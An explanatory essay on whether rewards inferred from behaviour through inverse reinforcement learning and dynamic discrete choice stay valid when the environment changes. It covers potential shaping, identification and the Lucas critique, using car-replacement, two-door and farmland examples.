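# When does a learned reward function stay valid after the environment changes?

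## What does it mean for a reward to survive a change of environment?

A reward function describes what someone wants by assigning a numerical payoff to every action in every situation. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from behaviour. In machine learning this is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and economists do largely the same thing under the name dynamic discrete choice (DDC). Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that economists mostly want to predict what people will do after a tax or a law changes, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train machines from expert demonstrations. Both aims rely on the assumption that what people want may stay the same when their circumstances change, even though what they do depends on those circumstances.

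### A car owner's problem

Suppose a car owner decides once a year whether to keep their car or replace it. The car's condition, sound or worn, is the *state*, and keeping and replacing are the *actions*. The *transition law* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this example, a sound car, new or not, has a one-in-ten chance of being worn a year later, and a worn car stays worn until the owner replaces it. The *environment* is everything outside the decision-maker that turns actions into outcomes, and it consists mostly of the transition law and the available actions.

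The *reward* is the immediate payoff. Suppose it is 5 for a year with a sound car and 2 for a year with a worn one, less 6 in any year when the owner buys a replacement. The *discount factor*, β, is the weight on a payoff one year away. At β = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today. A *decision rule* gives the probability of each action in each state. Machine learning researchers call this a "policy", but economists reserve that word for taxes, regulations and the like, so "decision rule" is less ambiguous.

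What the owner should maximise is the *value*, the total discounted reward expected from a state onward. It obeys an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state s is the highest total, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. With the numbers above, the best rule is to keep a sound car and replace a worn one. Replacing a worn car now has a value of 38.6, compared with 36.7 for waiting a year.

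Suppose the council now starts salting the roads in winter, so that a sound car has a one-in-two chance of being worn a year later. The owner's rewards haven't changed, but a new car no longer stays sound long enough to pay for itself. The best rule is now to keep the worn car indefinitely, which has a value of 20. An owner who keeps replacing worn cars out of habit gets 17.

Real owners do not follow any such rule to the letter, and both fields therefore model choice as partly random. The usual formula is the *softmax*, or logit, rule, under which better actions are more likely but never certain:

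probability of a in state s = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and carrying on from there, the sum runs over all the actions b open to the chooser, and τ sets how noisy the choice is. With two actions and τ = 1, the better one has a probability of 73% if its value is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. (The value of carrying on then has to allow for the randomness of later choices too, which would shift the figures for the car a little.)

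Economists and machine-learning researchers derived this formula from different assumptions. In DDC, the chooser always picks the best action, but the choices look random to an observer who lacks some of the chooser's information, such as a strange noise from the gearbox. In the machine-learning version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the designer adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a rule spreads its choices. The bonus makes a mixed rule optimal.

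### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

An observer with records of many car owners could copy the owners' behaviour. The records from before the salting show people keeping sound cars and replacing worn ones, and a program can learn that pattern as it would learn to label photographs. This is *imitation learning*, and it requires no assumptions about what the owners want or whether they choose well. In IRL, the observer instead works out which reward would make the recorded behaviour a sensible response to the transition law, then finds the best rule for that reward in any environment where a rule is needed.

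Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), thought the reward was worth inferring because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) explains why. Even a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy the transitions are, can make a learned decision rule useless, and there is no straightforward way to repair it. The reward remains valid. If the new setting has extra states, one can extend the reward to cover them but might have to discard the rule. The survey's running example is a car merging into heavy traffic, where recordings from freeway ramps could reveal how a typical driver trades speed against safety. On an icy ramp, the driver's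 braking habits would be wrong, but the goal of avoiding a collision would still apply.

This argument is sound for the driver's *true* reward, but an observer has only an estimate. Suppose someone studying the car owners before the salting wrongly valued a year with a worn car at 0 instead of 2. The mistake would do no harm on the old roads, where replacing worn cars is best under either value. On the salted roads, a machine acting on the mistaken reward would still replace worn cars and get 17 where 20 was possible, the same as if it had copied the old habit. A learned reward *transfers* to a new environment if acting optimally for it there is also nearly optimal for the true reward, which is a much stronger requirement than fitting the old behaviour.

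Economists make the same distinction between *reduced-form* and *structural* models. A reduced-form model summarises past behaviour without separating preferences from the environment, while a structural model tries to estimate the preferences. Rawat and Rust match the first to imitation learning and the second to IRL, and use Danish car taxes to show why the difference matters. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data provide almost no evidence about the effect of a large cut. A team led by Kenneth Gillingham estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax, then used them to compute the car market under other rates. They calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

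That forecast comes from a model, and its accuracy depends on whether the preferences stay the same. Reduced-form models can sometimes deal with change too. If the tax had gone up and down often enough, one could have treated it as another variable and estimated its effect from the data. Someone with records from towns with many different rates of wear could likewise predict replacement on salted roads without asking what the owners wanted. The structural approach is useful when the data contain no such variation, or when one wants to know about people's welfare, which a summary of behaviour does not measure.

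### From the throttle to the Lucas critique

The idea is half a century older than IRL. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the example of testing a car on a flat, dry road. We could measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle, and this relation would be good enough for driving. But it wouldn't explain how the car works, and it might break down as soon as any part of the car changed. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little *autonomy*, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, because they still describe one part of the mechanism when other parts change.

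Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. The more of an economy's conceivable structures a relation holds in, the more autonomous it is. He also distinguished autonomy from persistence. The throttle curve could hold for years if nobody touched the engine, but that would not be evidence about what happens when somebody does. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relations was an art, and that no analysis of the data could do it alone.

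Leonid Hurwicz gave "structural" a precise definition in 1962. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, explains that under this definition a relationship is structural if it is invariant to a class of policy interventions, and it then supports valid forecasts for policies in that class. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, adds that the class need not contain every intervention, and that being structural does not depend on a particular functional form or estimation method. Many economists now use the word more loosely, for any model with explicit equations for preferences, but such a model may contain no relationship that is invariant to the change of interest.

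Robert Lucas's 1976 essay *Econometric Policy Evaluation* made all this urgent. Governments were comparing policies using large forecasting models, which had separate equations for consumption, investment and wages, fitted to past data. Lucas argued that these comparisons were worthless, however well the models forecast the next few quarters. The equations describe people's decision rules, which are best responses to the taxes, prices and incomes they expect. When policy changes, those expectations change, and so do the equations.

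Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, put the argument in three lines, here without the random disturbances:

y = γE(x′)  (people respond to the policy they expect)

x′ = λx  (next year's policy depends on this year's)

y = λγx  (what an outsider sees)

Let x be a government subsidy and y the investment it prompts. With γ = 2, firms invest 2 for each unit of subsidy they expect next year. With λ = 0.9, nine-tenths of any subsidy survives into the following year. When the subsidy is 10, firms expect 9 and invest 18, so an economist who regresses investment on the subsidy finds a coefficient of 1.8. Then a new government lets subsidies lapse quickly, and λ falls to 0.2. At a subsidy of 10, firms now expect 2 and invest 4. The true coefficient is now 0.4, but the old regression still predicts an investment of 18. The firms' response to expected subsidies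 has not changed, since γ is still 2.

In learning terms, 1.8 is the copied decision rule, λ is the transition law, and γ is meant to be the reward. Recovering γ from the decision rule requires knowing λ. Here the record of past subsidies shows that λ was 0.9, so γ is 1.8 / 0.9 = 2, but an observer of human behaviour must also know what people *believed* λ to be. Forecasting how firms will respond to a change also requires the new λ, and the firms must have noticed it. Lucas thought responses were predictable when the government announces a change and people understand it, and largely unpredictable when it does not. The example defines γ as a constant, so it assumes that the reward survives the change rather than showing that it does.

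Lucas calculated how much the mistake could matter for the American investment tax credit. Earlier researchers had estimated the credit's effect as if firms took every change in it to be permanent. But a temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy equipment now that they would otherwise have bought later, which is why a government would use one in a recession. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15%, he found that a frent but always short-lived credit would stimulate investment about seven times as strongly as a permanent one. A credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would stimulate it about 4.5 times as strongly, though he expected slower adjustment by firms to reduce this somewhat. These are calculations from a simple model, not measurements, but an error of that size would be much larger than most of the differences between policies that a government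 might want to compare.

Marcellino and Salmon dispute the critique, arguing that firms as rational as Lucas supposed would know that governments change their minds and would already have chosen a decision rule that allows for it. Such a firm observes both λ and x, and its rule, y = λγx, is a fixed function of the two. When λ falls, the firm chooses a different y under the same rule. Marcellino and Salmon also suggest that people may prefer robust rules, which perform tolerably under a wide range of policies and would not need revising.

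The first of these objections seems to me-too quick if it is meant to rescue the old regression.

Data from years with a single λ cannot show how investment would respond to a different one, whatever rule the firms follow. The objection is reasonable when the data cover several values of λ, because the economist could then estimate the wider rule without isolating γ. Whether people use robust rules is an empirical question, and where they do, the copied 1.8 lasts as well as γ does. Every modeller also chooses what counts as a new environment. When Lucas's tax credit switches on, only the state changes, within a known environment. A change in the odds of switching creates a new environment, unless the modeller includes those odds in the state, in which case it is a change of state within a larger environment.

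Sometimes the reduced form is enough. If the government only raises the subsidy from 10 to 12 and lets it fade at the usual rate, the 1.8 gives the right answer and we don't need to know γ. Jacob Marschak recognized in 1953 that many questions require only some combination of the structural parameters that the policy leaves unchanged, a principle Heckman calls Marschak's Maxim. Such combinations are often much easier to estimate than the individual parameters.

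### Survive which change?

Hurwicz's definition implies that we can't call a reward transferable without saying which changes in the environment it transfers across. The car owner's world could change in at least seven ways, and these place quite different demands on the reward.

- More owners might start out with a worn car. The best rule does not depend on where one begins, so a change of starting states is harmless even to a copied rule, as long as the observer has seen enough people in the states that now matter.
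- The transition law might change, as it did when the council salted the roads.
- The discount factor might change. On the old roads, an owner with β = 0.5 does better to keep a worn car (a value of 4, against 3.5 for replacing it). This one is awkward to classify, since β may reflect a person's patience or, for a firm, the rate of interest.
- Payoffs might change. On the salted roads, a tax cut that lowers the price of a replacement from 6 to 5 makes replacing worthwhile again. To predict that, the observer must be able to alter the price and leave the owner's taste for sound cars as it was.
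- The available actions might change. Taking an option away is the easier case. If a leasing scheme arrives, the observer needs a payoff for something that no owner has ever chosen or refused.
- The population might change, when an observer applies the rewards of one town's drivers to another's.
- The preferences themselves might change. A year in a new car may alter how an owner feels about a worn one.

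The last of these would undermine the whole approach, and economists disagree about how seriously to take it. In his model of output and prices, Lucas expected a parameter reflecting tastes and technology to be reasonably stable over time and across similarly developed economies. Rust, in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, concedes that there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters.

"Policy-invariant" means different things in econometrics and reinforcement learning. In econometrics, *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) defines a causal relationship as policy-invariant if a policy variable can change without directly altering the relationship. In reinforcement learning, "policy invariance" means that one can change the *reward* without changing the optimal decision rule. Arora and Doshi mention the simplest case, rescaling the reward and adding a constant.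 If we double every payoff in the car example and add 3, the owner should still replace worn cars on the old roads and keep them on the salted ones.

So the economist's invariance is desirable, while the machine-learning kind is a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour can't be told apart from any record of it. Doubling the payoffs is harmless because it doesn't change the best rule in any environment. Other changes, including potential shaping, leave behaviour the same in one environment but alter it in another.

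## What can behaviour in one environment reveal about a reward?

Suppose an observer has unlimited records of people's choices in one environment, and knows the environment's transition law and the discount factor. The reward is *identified* if only one reward function could have produced those records. In the standard model, the reward is not identified. But the ambiguity has a known size and form, so we can work out how it affects predictions about a changed environment.

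### Two doors

A person stands in a hall with two buttons. The left button opens the door to room A, and the right button opens the door to room B. One period later, the person enters the open room and receives its reward, and the game ends. The reward is 1 in room A and 0 in room B, and pressing a button gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing left has a value of 0.9 and pressing right has a value of 0.

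Someone who always took the best action would press left every time, but an observer could conclude very little from that. Room A might be slightly better than room B or a thousand times better, or the person might simply enjoy pressing the left button. Even a reward of zero for everything would fit, because it makes all actions equally good, and The Gradient points out that this trivial solution is always available. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treated this ambiguity as a key issue and dealt with it by picking, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This produces a single answer, but the answer depends on the analyst's criterion as well as on the data.

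Noisy behaviour is more informative. Under the softmax rule with τ = 1, the person presses left with probability exp(0.9) / (exp(0.9) + 1) = 0.71. If the reward in room A were 2, the probability would be 0.86, and if it were 0, the probability would be 0.5. An observer can therefore use the frequency of left presses to infer how much better the left button is, and can rule out a reward of zero. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) uses this point to argue against the common impression that a constant reward can explain any behaviour. The extra information depends on the observer having the right formula for the noise.

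### One model, two accounts of the noise

The *soft Bellman equation* gives values that allow for the noise in later choices:

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The first line sums over the actions and the second over the possible next states. The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that a smooth function replaces the maximum. This function always exceeds the maximum, but by at most τ times the log of the number of actions, so the excess vanishes as τ goes to zero.

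Economists derive this equation from *taste shocks*, random numbers that the chooser adds to the actions' values in each period and the observer can't see. They usually assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The largest of the resulting sums then also has a Gumbel distribution, and its average is the expression for V(s) above. The probability that a particular action has the largest sum is the softmax formula. Rawat and Rust note that normally distributed shocks, a natural alternative, yield no such formulas and so require far more computation.

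In maximum-entropy IRL there are no shocks. The chooser picks a probability q(a) for each action, so as to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s, a) + τ H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a)

H is the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, makes q(a) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), which is softmax again. Substituting this into the objective gives the same V(s). In the hall, pressing left 71% of the time earns 0.64 on average plus an entropy bonus of 0.60, for a total of 1.24. Always pressing left earns 0.90 with no bonus, and tossing a coin earns 0.45 + 0.69 = 1.14. In the taste-shock version, 1.24 is the average value of the better button once the chooser knows that day's shocks.

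*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof of equivalence. If the shocks average zero and their scale matches the weight on entropy, both versions have the same values and choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care how random their own behaviour is, but they mention that the formula could also arise because finding out which option is better takes effort. We don't have to decide between these explanations to infer a reward.

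The noise in people's choices may consist of mistakes they didn't foresee. An early Bayesian form of IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, applies softmax to values from the *ordinary* Bellman equation, as if people expected to choose perfectly in every later choice. When there are several choices in a row, this model differs from one in which people foresee the noise, and it can attribute a different reward to the same behaviour.

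### From choices to differences in value

Write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. Dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions cancels their common denominator. With τ = 1, taking logs then gives

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

In the hall, the log of 0.71/0.29 is 0.9, which is the difference in value between the buttons. Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. (Setting τ to 1 amounts to measuring payoffs in units of the noise. Doubling both the payoffs and τ would leave every choice probability the same.)

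The inversion yields only differences between the actions' values. If both buttons were worth 100 more, the person would press them in the same proportions. In each state, the observer learns one number fewer than there are actions, because the probabilities sum to 1. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the observer has |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities from which to infer |S||A| rewards, a shortfall of one number per state. The car owner has two states and two actions, so the observer must infer four payoffs from two frequencies. The shortfall would be much larger if the observer also had to infer the discount factor and the chooser's beliefs about the transition law.

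The missing number is the value of the state. Softmax and the soft Bellman equation together imply that log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q by its definition and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we can choose any numbers for V. Each choice gives exactly one reward function, and acting on that reward produces exactly the recorded behaviour. We could compute the reward if we knew the value of every state, but behaviour gives us no direct information about those values. The paper describes the difficulty as disentangling immediate rewards from preferences about future states.

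Any two rewards that fit the same behaviour must therefore differ in the following way, for some function h of the state:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

This is *potential shaping*, and h is the *potential*. To see why it has no effect on behaviour, add up the extra terms along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[β h(s₁) − h(s₀)] + β [β h(s₂) − h(s₁)] + β² [β h(s₃) − h(s₂)] + …

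The extra terms all cancel except −h(s₀). The chooser is already in s₀ and can't change that, so the extra terms don't favour one path over another. The value of each state s falls by h(s), and the choice probabilities stay the same.

### Swapping the doors

The two-door game has four unknown payoffs, for the two buttons and the two rooms. The records supply a single fact about them:

(left button − right button) + 0.9 × (room A − room B) = 0.9

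The true reward satisfies this equation, because the buttons have equal rewards and room A's reward is 1 higher than room B's. A second reward function, which gives 0.9 for pressing left and 0 for either room, also satisfies it. This second function is a shaped version of the true reward, with h(A) = 1 and h equal to 0 elsewhere. Pressing left leads to room A, so shaping adds β h(A) = 0.9 to the reward for pressing left. It also subtracts h(A) = 1 from room A's reward, leaving 0.

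Now suppose a builder swaps the doors, so that the left button leads to room B. Under the true reward, the person follows room A and presses left only 29% of the time. Under the rival reward, the person still presses left 71% of the time. Many other combinations fit the original records as well:

| Extra payoff in room A | Extra payoff for pressing left | Left presses before the swap | Left presses after the swap |
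|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.9 | 71% | 6% |
| 1 (true) | 0 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 71% | 50% |
| 0 (rival) | 0.9 | 71% | 71% |
| −1 | 1.8 | 71% | 94% |

Extending the table in both directions could give any probability strictly between 0 and 1 after the swap. Without further assumptions, then, even unlimited data from the original hall place no limits on what the person will do in the new one. Choosing a row requires additional information, such as a known payoff for one action in every state or records from a second environment.

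The car owner is a more realistic case. The original owner gets 5 from a year with a sound car and 2 from a year with a worn one, and pays 6 to replace either. A second owner gets 4.91 and 2.1, and pays 6 to replace a sound car but only 5 to replace a worn one, as if a scrapyard gave them 1 for it. The second owner's payoffs come from shaping the original's with a potential of −1 for a worn car and 0 for a sound one. On the old roads, the two owners behave identically, including how often they make odd choices. On the salted roads, the original owner does best to keep a worn car, but the second does best to replace it, which is worth 21.6 to them, against 21 for keeping it. An observer who didn't know about the scrapyard could easily get the effect of the salting wrong, even with a perfect record of what owners did before.

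### Payoffs for actions and payoffs for destinations

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because designers often give a learning machine extra rewards to speed up its training, and these can backfire. If a robot earns a bonus for every step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back, it may do best to step back and forth. They showed that a bonus equal to a difference of potentials never changes the best decision rule, and that no other kind of bonus can guarantee this in general unless the designer knows more about the environment.

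This result applies to every environment because Ng and colleagues let the bonus depend on the state that the machine actually reaches. The rival reward in the two-door example would also remain valid after the doors move if we recorded it this way, as 0.9 for *arriving in room A from the hall*. The bonus would move with the room, and the person would press left 29% of the time, as they should. The rival reward fails when an observer records a payoff for each state and action instead. Doing so averages over the old transition law and turns a payoff for reaching room A into a payoff for pressing left, which stays the same under the new transition law when it should change.

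The records don't show which version is right. Some people do like pressing the left button, and before the swap, a bonus for the button has the same effect on behaviour as a bonus for the room behind it. The observer therefore has to decide on other grounds whether the 0.9 is for the button or the room.

### A perfect fit that adds nothing

One of the rewards that fit is particularly easy to compute. If we set V to zero in every state, the formula for the reward reduces to

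r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. In the hall it assigns −0.34 to pressing left and −1.24 to pressing right. It assigns 0 to each room, where the person has only one thing to do. The observer can compute it without knowing the environment or choosing a discount factor. It is perfect by the usual standards of model fitting, because a chooser who maximises r̂ behaves exactly as the records show.

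Suppose we use the learned reward r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s) to predict behaviour under a new transition law. The exponentials of these rewards are the original action probabilities, which sum to 1 in every state. The log of 1 is 0, so a value function of zero everywhere still solves the soft Bellman equation under any new transition law. Since every future state has the same value, the agent has no reason to respond to a change in where actions lead. Optimising r̂ in the new environment therefore gives the same action probabilities as copying the original policy.

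The estimator is the true reward shaped by its own value function. The online course notes *Reward Shaping* mention that, in general, this choice of potential makes the new value function zero. Machine-learning researchers call this shaped reward the *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state. The advantage includes everything the chooser expected to gain later in the old environment.

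An analyst can end up with something like r̂ unintentionally. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat the chooser as *myopic*, meaning that only the immediate reward affects the choice. The methods do this by making the probability of a whole path, apart from the part due to chance, proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When transitions are random, that formula need not match the behaviour of someone who plans ahead. Since V can be anything, the myopic reading is consistent with any recorded behaviour, so a good fit is no evidence for it.

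### The same gap in two literatures

Economists reached most of these results first. John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines became the model for DDC. For each candidate reward, the analyst solves the soft Bellman equation and checks how probable the reward makes the observed choices. Hotz and Miller used the inversion to get value differences directly from choice frequencies, without solving the equation for each candidate. The inversion also showed how little the frequencies determine about the reward. Rust discussed this problem in 1994, and in 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar gave the general result that rewards fitting the same choices differ by a function of the state in the way described above. A model with only a few parameters can still give a unique estimate, because the assumed form of the reward supplies information that the choices don't.

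According to the *Reward Shaping* notes, Evan Porteus described a close relative of potential shaping in operations research in 1975. Ng and colleagues arrived at potential shaping in 1999, and in 2000 Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given rule is optimal. Both results concerned choosers who always take the best action. Cao and colleagues published the full description for noisy choosers in 2021, citing econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar. Kim and colleagues remarked the same year that the econometric work was not widely known among IRL researchers. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) call Cao and colleagues' result a rediscovery.

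The two fields could ignore each other for so long partly because the gap matters less for IRL's aims than for DDC's. DDC needs the exact reward, as Kang and colleagues explain, while a set of rewards compatible with the data can be enough for IRL. If the goal is a machine that drives like the expert on the same roads, any reward in the set will do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general test. The data are good enough for a given use if every change to the reward that they can't detect also makes no difference to that use. Potential shaping, for example, makes no difference to imitation in the original environment, but in general it does affect prediction under a new transition law.

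### When a deadline helps

So far we have assumed that the chooser behaves the same way at every date. Kim and colleagues studied choosers who have a fixed deadline, know exactly where each action leads, and have payoffs that don't change over time. They found that the behaviour of such choosers can sometimes reveal the reward completely, apart from a constant added to every payoff.

A variant of the two-door game shows how. The person returns to the hall after each room, and the game stops immediately after the tenth press, before the person enters another room. For the first nine presses, someone who wants to be in room A and someone who likes the left button both press left 71% of the time. At the tenth press, the one who likes the button still presses it 71% of the time, but the one who wants room A has no reason to prefer either button and presses left half the time. In terms of shaping,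 the extra payoffs along a path now add up to −h(s₀) plus a term that depends on where the person is when the game stops, and this second term affects behaviour as the deadline approaches.

The general theorem uses a diagram with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow from each point to every point that can come next. If every point can be reached from every other by following arrows, and the deadline is long enough, then the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the diagram is *aperiodic*, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every round trip.

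The two-door variant fails this test because the person alternates between hall and room, so every round trip has an even length. The tenth press shows whether the person cares about the button or the room, but adding any amount c to the reward for each button and subtracting c/0.9 from the reward for each room would still leave behaviour unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless if the builder only swaps the doors, but it could matter if a door jammed and left the person in the hall for another turn. A third button that did nothing would make the diagram aperiodic, since the person could then stay in the hall for a turn. Kim and colleagues similarly advise that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse likes from its route through a maze should let the mouse stay where it is.

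Random transitions can prevent behaviour from revealing the reward. If the chooser's actions don't affect the next state, then a state whose reward is 10 higher than the others has no effect on behaviour, whatever the deadline. Kim and colleagues left open when rewards can be identified in random environments, and Cao and colleagues partly answered the question. They assume the observer knows the reward at the deadline, and show that the other rewards can be identified if the transition diagram meets requirements like those above and each state offers at least as many actions with genuinely different effects as there are possible next states. In the car example, the worn state meets the second requirement because keeping and replacing the car lead to the two possible next states with different odds. The sound state doesn't, because a sound car and its replacement wear out at the same rate.

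The payoffs must be constant, because Cao and colleagues show that if the reward may vary from one date to the next, the original ambiguity returns, and any value can be assigned to each state at every date before the last. The method also requires records of many people who share the same reward, since each person meets a deadline only once, whereas with no deadline one very long history can be enough to estimate the choice probabilities.

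## Which predictions hold even when the reward is not pinned down?

If every reward that fits the records gives the same prediction about a new environment, an observer can use any of them without knowing which is the true one. Economists call such a prediction *identified*, even though the reward is not.

In the two-door game, the true reward is 1 in room A, and the rival reward is 0.9 for pressing the left button. Both imply that the person presses left 71% of the time. Suppose the builder leaves the doors alone but changes something else:

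- The builder pays a bonus of 0.5 for each left press. The left button is now worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 more than the right under both rewards, so the person presses it 80% of the time either way.
- The builder doubles whatever room A pays. Under the true reward, left is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the person presses it 86% of the time. Under the rival, room A pays nothing, so there is nothing to double and the figure stays at 71%.
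- The discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Under the true reward, left is now worth 0.5, which gives 62%. Under the rival, the payoff comes at the moment of pressing, so the figure is still 71%.

Instead of doubling the reward for room A, the builder could add 1 to it. Under the true reward this is the same change, but now the rival reward also gives 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and hence the same 86%. So an observer can predict the effect of an improvement to room A if they know that it adds 1 to the reward, but not if they know only that it doubles the reward.

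### A test for any change

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a test that covers almost any change an economist might want to study. Any two rewards that fit the records differ by potential shaping. After the change is applied to both, the two rewards predict the same behaviour in the new environment exactly when they still differ by potential shaping there, though perhaps with a different potential.

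The test itself uses matrices. Let F_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Let I be the identity matrix, and pick any action J as a reference. Then define

A_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹

and let Ã_a be the same expression with the new transition law and discount factor. Suppose the change multiplies the payoffs of action a by a matrix H_a and then adds some known numbers. (If the change doubles the payoffs in one state, H_a has a 2 in that state's place on the diagonal and 1 in the others.) When the available actions and states stay the same, the prediction is identified if and only if, for every action a,

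H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J

This condition doesn't involve the known numbers, so adding them is always harmless. It doesn't involve the payoffs either, so an observer can test it using only the transition law, before estimating any reward. A known change in the noise distribution doesn't affect the result. Non-linear changes to payoffs are much harder to handle, because a version of the condition then has to hold for every reward that fits.

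### Known amounts and percentages

The first of these results was that predictions still hold when a change adds known amounts to the payoffs. Aguirregabiria proved this in 2010 for choices between two options with a deadline. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and separately Norets and Tang, extended it in 2014 to choices with no deadline, and Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) extended it to any number of options and to environments that vary over time. The result covers many real policies, including tuition subsidies, payments for scrapping old cars and attendance bonuses for teachers. For example, a council grant of 1 towards each replacement car would have the same effect on the original car owner as on the one with the scrapyard, as long as the roads don't change. The observer must express the amount in the same units as the payoffs, which for a grant in euros means knowing how much a euro matters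 relative to the noise in people's choices.

Norets and Tang also showed that predictions hold when *all* payoffs are multiplied by the same number. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that predictions hold under only three kinds of linear change to payoffs, whatever the transition law: adding known amounts, multiplying every payoff by one number, and adding the same quantity to every payoff, which has no effect on behaviour. If only some payoffs change by a percentage, predictions hold only in special cases. The change must at least apply the same percentage to every action's payoff in a given state, and if the percentage is different in every state, the actions must have no effect on what happens next.

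Economists commonly simulate percentage changes. Rust predicted how often a garage would replace bus engines at different replacement costs. If we read this as a percentage increase in the cost, say because mechanics' wages rise by 10%, the prediction fails the test. It then depends on Rust's assumptions that a replacement costs the same at any mileage and that a bus with a new engine costs nothing to run.

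A simulated firm shows how large the errors can be. In each period, the firm decides whether to be in a market. It pays a cost to enter, pays a fixed cost while it stays, and gets a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers rarely have data on these costs, so they usually set one to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues computed the firm's behaviour from known payoffs, then recovered the payoffs under two such assumptions. All three rewards in the table fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. The last two columns give the probability that the firm enters when demand is low, which was 73.0% before any subsidy.

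| Reward | Entry cost | Scrap value | Fixed cost | Entry after a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry after a 10% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value set to 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 6 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to 0 | 113.5 | 120 | 0 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

The very large numbers in the last row come from potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.95, a fixed cost of 5.5 in every period is equivalent to a single sum of 5.5/0.05 = 110. Removing the fixed cost therefore adds 110 to the scrap value and 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 to the entry cost. The entry cost becomes 113.5, and a 10% subsidy is then large enough for the firm to make money by entering for about 102 and leaving a period later for 120. In the middle row the entry cost is negative, which means the firm is paid to enter. The 10% subsidy reduces that payment, so fewer firms enter. Under the true reward,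 a 10% subsidy and a subsidy of 0.9 are the same policy, because 0.9 is 10% of the true entry cost.

The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. Kalouptsidi and colleagues modelled whether the owners of fields in several hundred counties planted crops each year between 2008 and 2013. One version of their model followed earlier work by Scott and set the unobserved costs and benefits of *not* planting to zero. The other used farmland sale prices to measure the value of each state, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

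They first asked how planting would respond in the long run to a lasting 10% rise in crop returns. The data contain measures of those returns, so the size of the increase is effectively known, and both versions gave an elasticity of 0.57. They then simulated something like a fertiliser tax by raising the cost of replanting a field in proportion to the estimated benefit of resting it for a year. The version with the zeros predicted that cropland would increase by 32%, while the version with land prices predicted a 16% fall.

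The reason is that, in most counties, owners are less likely to plant a field after a year's rest than straight after a crop. If not planting is assumed to be free, the model can explain this only if rest is harmful. It put the average cost of planting at $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a year without one, so the tax acted as a subsidy in the model. With land prices, the costs were $1,229 and $1,119, which made rest slightly beneficial. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the second version assumes that the price of a field equals its value to the owner. But the data did reject the assumption that not planting is free, and a tax on fertiliser is unlikely to increase planting.

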